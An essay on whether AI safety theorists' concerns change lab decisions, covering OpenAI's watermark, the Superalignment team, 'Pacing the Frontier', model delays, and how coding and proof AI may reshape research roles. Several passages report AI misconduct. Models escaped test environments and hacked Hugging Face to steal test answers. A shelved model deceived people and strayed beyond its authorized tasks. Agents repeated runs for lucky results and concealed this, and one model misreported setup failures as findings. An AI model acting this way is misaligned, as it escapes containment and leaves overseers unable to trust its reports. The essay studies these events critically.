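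Jan Hendrik Kirchner, then an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working watermarking prototype by November 2022. In May 2024, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he still hoped to spend his last months at the company "shepherding watermarking toward deployment", and that interest had risen recently "after a long delay". In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. OpenAI had surveyed ChatGPT's users, and nearly 30 percent said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. OpenAI also gave non-commercial reasons, saying that people could remove the mark by having another model reword the text and that the tool might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

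OpenAI's decision not to release Aaronson's watermark is the strongest case for the commercial explanation. Aaronson had an international reputation, two very senior sponsors, a mathematical guarantee and a prototype built by an engineer. Google put a different text watermark into its Gemini chatbot, and reported in 2024 that a trial on about 20 million answers had found no loss of quality. Google may have had less to fear because it earned most of its money elsewhere.

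Aaronson also had little authority, as a temporary contractor with no shares in the company. One reader of his blog suggested that technology companies keep some teams, which engineers dismiss as "science projects", mainly to please valued technical staff. The reader thought safety theory at OpenAI might be one of these projects, but offered no evidence for this. Aaronson said people there were "dead serious" about making AI go well, but admitted that he had mostly met colleagues who cared about safety.

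In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reversed its decision within days. Aaronson concluded that AI companies would never slow down just because safety researchers were getting "bad vibes". Slowing down would take "dramatic empirical evidence", either from real life or a controlled experiment. He therefore came to think that research on dangerous abilities mattered more than other kinds of safety work, although he still saw an urgent need for better theory.

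### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave Sutskever and Leike a team to work on the purely theoretical concern that people would be unable to control an AI system much more capable than themselves. Their plan, which had a four-year deadline, was to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike discusses the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

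Fortune reported that the team never got the promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI may have let the team down without literally breaking its promise, because it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and over four years. It could therefore count other teams' work and say that it had until 2027.

The team tried to turn its concern into an experiment. In December 2023 it published a study that used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, simulating people supervising a system smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed roughly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than the weaker model but well below its own full ability. The result gave other researchers something to measure and improve, but it evidently did not protect the team.

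Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI split up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Leike's own explanation was commercial. Internal politics is another possible explanation. Sutskever, the team's most senior member, had joined the board's attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned, which left the team in a poor position to ask for scarce chips. The low standing of theorists is the weakest of the three explanations, since Sutskever was a co-founder and chief scientist and Leike was an established experimenter. Still, OpenAI could easily postpone the team's work because the danger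 lay in the future, whereas customers would notice at once if ChatGPT ran out of chips.

### Safety work that also makes models better

Leo Gao, a Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI, reportedly said that the company heavily favors safety work that also makes its models more capable. The remark comes secondhand from a 2025 online discussion. One participant had claimed that safety teams at most labs mainly reassure the public and make models more obedient. An interpretability researcher at another lab replied that this broader claim was very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI, and someone then cited Gao's remark as evidence about OpenAI.

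The researcher also argued that commercial incentives can help safety, because no company wants its AI to assist a bioterrorist. On this view, how much a team achieves depends on how well it finds useful projects that the rest of the company will not resist. The first participant accepted that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be doing somewhat better, but still thought their work gave too many ideas to colleagues who were making models more capable.

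OpenAI's history gives Gao's reported remark some support, because a safety argument helped to staff a project that led to the company's most successful product. Ngo recalls that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, described WebGPT as an alignment project in 2021 because a model that could look things up online might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and one member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

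Gao's own job is evidence to the contrary. He led a 2024 study that looked for recognizable concepts inside GPT-4. The study had no obvious benefit to the model's performance, but OpenAI paid for it and for follow-up work.

The head of scalable oversight at Anthropic doubts that anyone can cleanly separate alignment work from other AI development. Many of the faults that customers notice in AI products are alignment problems, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably make the products more valuable. The same researcher admitted to publishing less than before, partly because some of the work would help competitors and colleagues would object. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with overall progress in AI.

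If these researchers are right, a lab that chose safety projects only for their safety value would still choose many that improved its models. Gao's remark is a criticism only if OpenAI passes over better safety projects because they have no other benefit. In that case, theorists who study systems that do not exist yet would be the most likely to be passed over, since their work rarely improves the current model.

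In 2024, OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, from users. The decision shows how a safety argument can succeed when it suits the business. If trainers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide bad intentions behind acceptable words. If they reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, and the company can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought so that the company would not come under pressure to tidy it up. Hiding it also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on it. Pachocki says this was a secondary reason, but the decision would have been harder if the two reasons had conflicted.

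### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that could help slow AI development when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic had published a similar statement a week earlier. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On July 28 employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement to the alarm that followed the breach.

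Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter in full. The signers warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the automation of AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

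Very senior people signed this statement of a theoretical concern about a future acceleration. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 names. The first four are Schulman, Pachocki, Jared Kaplan and Shengjia Zhao, each the chief scientist or chief science officer of a company. Mark Chen is fifth and Amodei seventh, so whoever arranged the list apparently thought scientific reputation would impress readers more than a chief executive's title.

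People who build systems also signed, including Anthropic's infrastructure lead, OpenAI's lead for pretraining systems and Tristan Hume, who wrote Anthropic's test for performance engineers. Evidently not all engineers at the labs dismiss dangers that no one has measured, but the list does not show that most of them share the concern. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, and some of the signers were recruiters and salespeople. About a quarter of the signers on the first day's list withheld their names.

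Signers disagreed about how far to go. Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. The Decoder reported that Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. A signer from Google DeepMind gave perhaps the clearest theoretical reason, which was that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

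The common text is milder than Gao's comment. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity. He compared the opening sentence to engineers promising that a bridge would improve commutes when many experts expected it to collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was right, because fewer people would have signed a stronger statement. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

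OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but neither announced a slowdown because of it. The obvious reason is commercial pressure, which the signers themselves cited. A skeptic could add that it was easy for the companies to ask the government to act, since doing so committed them to nothing. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree among themselves on a way to pace development.

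On September 6 Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He called the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science" and saw little chance, without help from more powerful AI, of a satisfactory theory of how models generalize. He treated this ignorance as a reason for caution. His case was only partly theoretical, because OpenAI's tests also showed that it was becoming less able to rely on reading the chain of thought.

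Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised that the company would hold back further scaling "as needed". But he also said it was working toward AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached a record in mid-August, so even his argument had not yet visibly changed the pace of research.

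### Two delays in late 2026

Three weeks after Pachocki's essay, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety and a signer of the joint statement, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

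The concern had already been demonstrated, so Jain did not have to persuade executives that a future danger was plausible. The decision went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, but the company may also have had commercial reasons for it, since a deceptive model could have driven away customers and invited regulation after the Hugging Face breach. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

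On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He had therefore accepted a setback because of what might go wrong, which theorists often ask labs to do and Aaronson had thought would never happen without dramatic evidence.

Aaronson may have been partly right, because such evidence had already appeared that year. In August, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026) had cited cases in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their training environments and hacked real organizations. Amodei could have been responding to such cases in general, without a new incident in mind. The delay was also fairly small. Smaller experiments continued, and forecasters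 at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

Commercial pressure explains this decision less well than the others, since a company that releases a model late can lose customers to rivals. Anthropic may gain from a reputation for caution, especially as it prepares to go public. But reputation alone would not explain why it chose to delay training instead of doing something less expensive.

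### Did argument work only for senior people?

| Case | Who held the concern | Evidence | Decision | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems too complex to judge, 2017–2021 | Christiano, an influential theorist | Argument | OpenAI built RLHF, not amplification | Weak at first, stronger once it had customers |
| Text watermark, 2022–2024 | Aaronson, a famous professor on a temporary contract | Mathematical proof and prototype | OpenAI did not release it | Strong: users said they might leave |
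| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Leike | Argument and early experiments | The team did not get the promised share of chips | Strong, but Sutskever had also lost a power struggle |
| Hidden chain of thought, 2024 | Pachocki and the developers of o1 | Argument | OpenAI hid the reasoning from users | Strong: it also hindered copying |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Chief scientists and about 1,200 other employees | Argument, after a breach | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it but announced no slowdown | Strong: no lab wanted to slow down alone |
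| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Jain, head of safety | Failed alignment tests | OpenAI shelved the model | Mixed: lost sales, but a bad release could also be expensive |
| Training delay, November 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Argument, after incidents earlier in the year | Anthropic waited at least six weeks | Weak: rivals could gain ground |

In two of these cases, the hidden chain of thought and Anthropic's delay, senior people persuaded a lab to change what it did. But Christiano, Sutskever and Pachocki were also senior or widely respected, and none of them got everything he argued for. Seniority looks nearly necessary in these cases, but it is clearly not sufficient.

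Formal authority explains these cases better than prestige does. Amodei could delay the training run himself, whether or not his colleagues admired theory. Sutskever had at least as much scientific prestige as Amodei but could not assign chips to his own team. Aaronson had prestige but no authority. If this reading is right, theorists would gain more from control over a budget or a release than from greater respect.

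In July Gao called publicly for a coordinated slowdown, in one of about 70 comments that signers left on the statement's website. Pachocki, also at OpenAI, expressed a similar hope about six weeks later and made headlines. The two cases are only roughly comparable, because Pachocki wrote a long essay and included evidence from OpenAI's own tests. Neither had stopped OpenAI's research by the time the essay appeared.

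Whether an argument favors building or restraint may matter as much as who makes it. Amodei won support for larger language models before anyone could prove they would be worth the expense, and Irving, who was not among DeepMind's leaders, later persuaded that lab to build them too. Labs can test an argument for building something by seeing whether the thing works, but they may never get to test an argument for restraint. Executives therefore have more chances to learn which advocates of building to trust than which advocates of restraint.

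Seven cases, mostly from one company, cannot settle these questions. The later ones also took place after AI agents had broken into real systems, so a theorist making Christiano's argument in 2026 might get a better hearing than he did, whatever position the theorist held.

### Resignations and quiet successes

The public record is also a biased sample. Reporters covered Leike's resignation within hours, but if a manager had changed a training plan that week because of a theorist's memo, probably no one outside the company would have known.

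Suppose labs accept 40 of every 100 theoretical concerns and reject 60. If outsiders hear about one in 20 of the accepted concerns and one in four of the rejected ones, they will know of two accepted concerns and 15 rejected ones. The labs will seem to accept about 12 percent of concerns rather than 40 percent.

The evidence can also be biased in the other direction, by leaving out warnings that labs rejected. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and people who refused risked losing their shares. Aaronson told readers that he had no such agreement as far as he knew, and as a contractor he had no shares to lose. Employees with more to lose may have kept quiet about warnings that were rejected. Companies also have an incentive to publicize the warnings they accepted. Ngo notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's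 decision to push the frontier of AI, even though many people had understood that it would not. He suspects that staff got used to the change gradually, but some may have agreed with it and others may have objected in private.

People who hold back work for safety reasons get little credit, even when they describe what they did. A researcher at ACS, a Prague group that studies multi-agent systems, told Ngo that its members had seen several promising ways to make language models more capable in early 2023. They chose not to write them up and continued their theoretical work. The researcher said the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Another commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of such ideas and revealing the text once someone else had made the same discovery. A third replied that proving an idea was good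 would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something the author did not intend to use.

The same researcher pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo became an influential critic of OpenAI partly because he had worked there. Someone with the same worries who had refused to join would have had trouble getting attention. Lab experience can therefore raise a theorist's standing with the public even if colleagues at the lab took little notice.

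Lab leaders' decisions to hold back sometimes become known later. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not put it on sale until March 2023, partly because its leaders worried about starting a race. Ngo, otherwise very critical of the company, counts this in its favor.

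## How AI that writes code and proofs may change the ordering

Engineers gained standing at the labs when making thousands of chips work together was among the hardest parts of building a model. If colleagues most respect the scarcest skill, AI that writes code should lower engineers' standing. People who are good at choosing questions and interpreting results should gain standing, because they would become the bottleneck. Many theorists are good at this, but so are many experimenters.

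### Why faster coding could make judgment more valuable

Suppose a research project takes 20 weeks: two to choose the question, 16 to build and run the experiment, and two to interpret the result. Halving the building time saves eight weeks, while halving the thinking time saves two. If AI makes the building eight times faster, it takes two weeks and the whole project takes six. Halving the building time again would then save one week, less than the two weeks saved by halving the thinking time.

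In general, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k),

where s is the share of time that went into building and k is how many times faster the building has become. With s = 0.8 and k = 8, the project goes 3.3 times faster. It can never go more than five times faster unless the thinking speeds up too. Programmers call this Amdahl's law.

Good choices also count for more when a lab runs more projects. If someone's advice raises the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, then over two years a team that finishes 10 projects a year gains one extra success, while a team that finishes 33 a year gains about three.

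This holds only while the lab cannot test every idea. A lab that has 100 ideas but can run only 20 experiments benefits from someone good at choosing among them, as does a lab that receives more safety concerns than it can check. If the lab can run all 100 experiments, it will find every good idea without that skill. Judgment therefore gains the most value if coding becomes easy while something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits the number of experiments. It also remains valuable for questions about future systems, which no present experiment can settle.

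AI that writes code could help theorists more directly. A theorist who worries that a model will learn to exploit its checker has often needed an engineer's help to demonstrate the problem. With a good coding agent, the theorist could build the experiment alone and would need only the chips to run it.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures measure

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported this in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), citing the amended registration statement for Anthropic's share sale. The figure doesn't measure how difficult or important the code was, or who decided that Anthropic needed it. It also depends on which code the company counts. Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, Claude wrote just over 80 percent of production code, but more than 90 percent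 when scripts and experimental code were included.

According to the same filing, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had reported eight times for the second quarter in *When AI builds itself*, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

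These figures are compatible. If researchers had spent half their time writing code and AI made that part 45 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that the whole job would go just under twice as fast. Some of the new code is also work that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

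Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research is more relevant to judgment. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised this work, and the figure does not mean that Claude set 26 percent of the company's research priorities or that research went 26 percent faster. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has reason to report rapid progress because it is about to sell shares.

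OpenAI's researchers still do most of the planning. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work they gave to agents, Fortune reported, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours per eight-hour day, not that researchers discovered 3.1 times as much. The record number of experiments per researcher in August is also ambiguous because OpenAI had more computing power by then, according to The Rundown AI.

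Engineers may already be losing one source of standing. Fortune reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said work had run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running. Asking Claude doesn't create the small debt that each favor did. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how engineers could lose respect without any change in their titles or pay.

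### What safety employers expect

In late 2025, most of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors, the conceptual thinkers, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. At the time they still preferred Iterators, as the labs do now, judging by their job advertisements.

The forecast is less favorable to theorists than it sounds, because the description of Connectors has changed. In 2024 MATS described them as people who link theory to experiment, but in the newer study they are people who "create entirely new research paradigms", which few theorists have done. Replying to a reader, MATS said that labs expected AI to replace much of what Iterators do within a few years, and wanted someone like a Connector and an Iterator combined, or at least an Iterator with "extreme research taste". Research taste is the ability to pick promising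 questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. The same reader asked how accurate the 2024 interviewees' predictions had been, but MATS had not checked.

The interviewees also said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than junior engineers do. A senior engineer notices when generated code is poorly designed and tells the agent how to improve it. A junior engineer often accepts the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organizations therefore expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

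AI that writes code could raise the standing of engineers who know what good code looks like and lower that of beginners who mainly produce it. It could also make good judges of code scarcer in the long run. New employees at Anthropic usually start with tasks that someone else has specified and are trusted with more open-ended problems as they gain experience. If agents take the early tasks, fewer people will get that experience, and those who already have it will be harder to replace.

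### How well AI chooses questions and judges results

The scarcity argument depends on AI being worse at judgment than at coding. Epoch AI tested this in November 2026 by giving six models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

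*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the better result achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, and the model behind it seemed to have copied earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that luck would make their methods look better. One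 model's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and the other's didn't mention it.

A theorist who lets agents run experiments but cannot read the code or the logs could therefore publish a lucky run as a discovery. Newer models in the test also failed to match the paper's results, even though they had probably seen it in training, which suggests that implementing a difficult idea is still hard, as is thinking of one.

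AI does better at checking than at inventing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks writing and reviewing studies, mostly about small language models. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise describes the research as rigorous but still needing human guidance. Engineers and theorists who mainly find errors in other people's work may therefore face competition from AI sooner than those who find new questions.

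However, judgment may not stay scarce. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude for a better next step. A model acting as judge preferred Claude's suggestion 51 percent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent when it came from the best model of April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgment is improving. It does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had done badly.

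AI may also be able to learn people's taste. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that AI had derived from the scientists' own papers. The leading models predicted the ratings poorly, but a small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 percent better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the result may not carry over to AI research. They also favored ideas resembling their own, which suggests that a model trained to imitate expert taste could learn experts' biases too.

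### Proofs are getting cheaper too

Theorists who mainly write proofs face the same competition from AI as engineers who mainly write code. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc.

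The change of sign makes the calculation much harder for large tables. A computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in a few thousand steps. Calculating the permanent directly means adding up about 2.4 quintillion products (20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1). Faster methods exist, but the proofs show that no method can keep the number of additions and multiplications below a fixed power of the table's size, such as its cube. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year so far.

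According to 黄 (2026) in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model in October, some with versions that a computer can check. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in the 1990s after years of work.

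Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to measure, which is a reason to expect AI to improve at coding and proving together. A test can show whether a program works, and a proof checker can show whether each step of a proof follows, but neither can show whether a definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word. So AI may lower the value of work that a computer can check, in both engineering and theory, more than it raises theory above engineering.

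A safety theorist who argues about future systems is then relatively safe from competition. But a scarce skill brings status only if colleagues can recognize it. A manager who cannot tell a good argument about superintelligence from a bad one may keep ignoring both, even if few people can make the good one. AI agents could help, since a theorist who can state a concern precisely enough may get one to prove part of it within hours.

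### Chips stay scarce

Anthropic writes that carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. Suppose ten researchers each propose five experiments a month, and the lab has enough chips to run all 50. If AI agents let each researcher prepare 40, the lab has 400 proposals but can still run only 50. The person who allocates chips could previously approve every proposal and must now reject seven of every eight.

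Whoever allocates the chips gains influence over both theorists and experimenters. OpenAI executives had ranked about 300 projects even before agents became this capable, and their ranking would matter more with more proposals. They might also give a larger share of the chips to a few top researchers, since agents let one person direct much more work. Pachocki, who helped rank the projects, warns of "extreme concentration of power" in a world where "a few people operating a large computer" could do what once took thousands of experts.

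Buying more chips would not necessarily end the shortage. Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and will need still more. He also concludes from the filing that a special class of shares will let the founders largely control the company indefinitely. They would then have the final say over a very large supply of chips, even if the relative prestige of their staff changed.

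A theorist could still benefit by helping the people who allocate chips choose between proposed experiments. If a calculation shows that 100 of 400 proposals cannot work, the lab can use those chips for better proposals, and executives can see the saving. A theorist who warns that all 400 test the wrong question will find it harder to persuade them.

### Hiring engineers to automate research

Labs are also hiring people to automate the judgment that theorists hope to be valued for. OpenAI's advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* offers $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus shares for work on a team focused on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. The people hired will design tests of "research judgment", including how well a model generates hypotheses, and train models in the abilities they lack.

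OpenAI wants experience in training or testing models, building agents, producing data or running large computer systems. It also wants people who think rigorously about scientific quality and research taste, as a good theorist would. But it does not ask for theoretical work, and someone without practical experience would have trouble qualifying. The team it hires could make judgment easier to obtain, as earlier engineers did with coding, and its members would probably get the credit.

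Automating AI research is central to the labs' plans. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's top priorities. As long as executives believe this work is central, the engineers who do it are likely to keep high standing even if AI writes all their code.

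### Three possible outcomes

| Outcome | What would cause it | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists rise | Agents run experiments reliably, but people still choose better questions | Labs regularly advertise conceptual jobs that do not require software experience |
| Senior experimenters keep their lead | Agents still need supervision by people who know how experiments go wrong | Junior technical openings shrink, while senior ones still require a record of experiments |
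| Both lose standing to whoever allocates computing power | Agents get good at choosing as well as doing, and chips stay scarce | Researchers join or leave labs mainly over a promised share of chips |

The evidence from late 2026 best supports the second outcome. Agents make mistakes that an experienced experimenter would catch, and the labs MATS described want taste and experimental skill in the same person. Some theorists could do well under this outcome by learning to supervise agents, which is easier than learning to write all the code themselves.

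There are already signs of the third outcome too. Recruits to Meta's superintelligence lab asked for chips in 2025. If this outcome came about, theorists' prospects would depend less on their colleagues' respect than on whether the few people who control the chips listened to them. A safety concern could be acted on faster because fewer people would need persuading, but the first executive who disagreed could also block it.

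Hiring habits could delay any of these changes. Jared Kaplan has predicted that AI may match the papers of the best theoretical physicists within a few years. In 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a physicist replies that even this would not quickly replace theorists, because universities hire people who can win grants and whose work their current researchers find promising. Labs don't depend on grants and can change course faster, but their research managers are often former star experimenters, who may keep hiring people like themselves.

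Theorists may also have little time to benefit. The MATS interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable by about the end of 2027, and OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.
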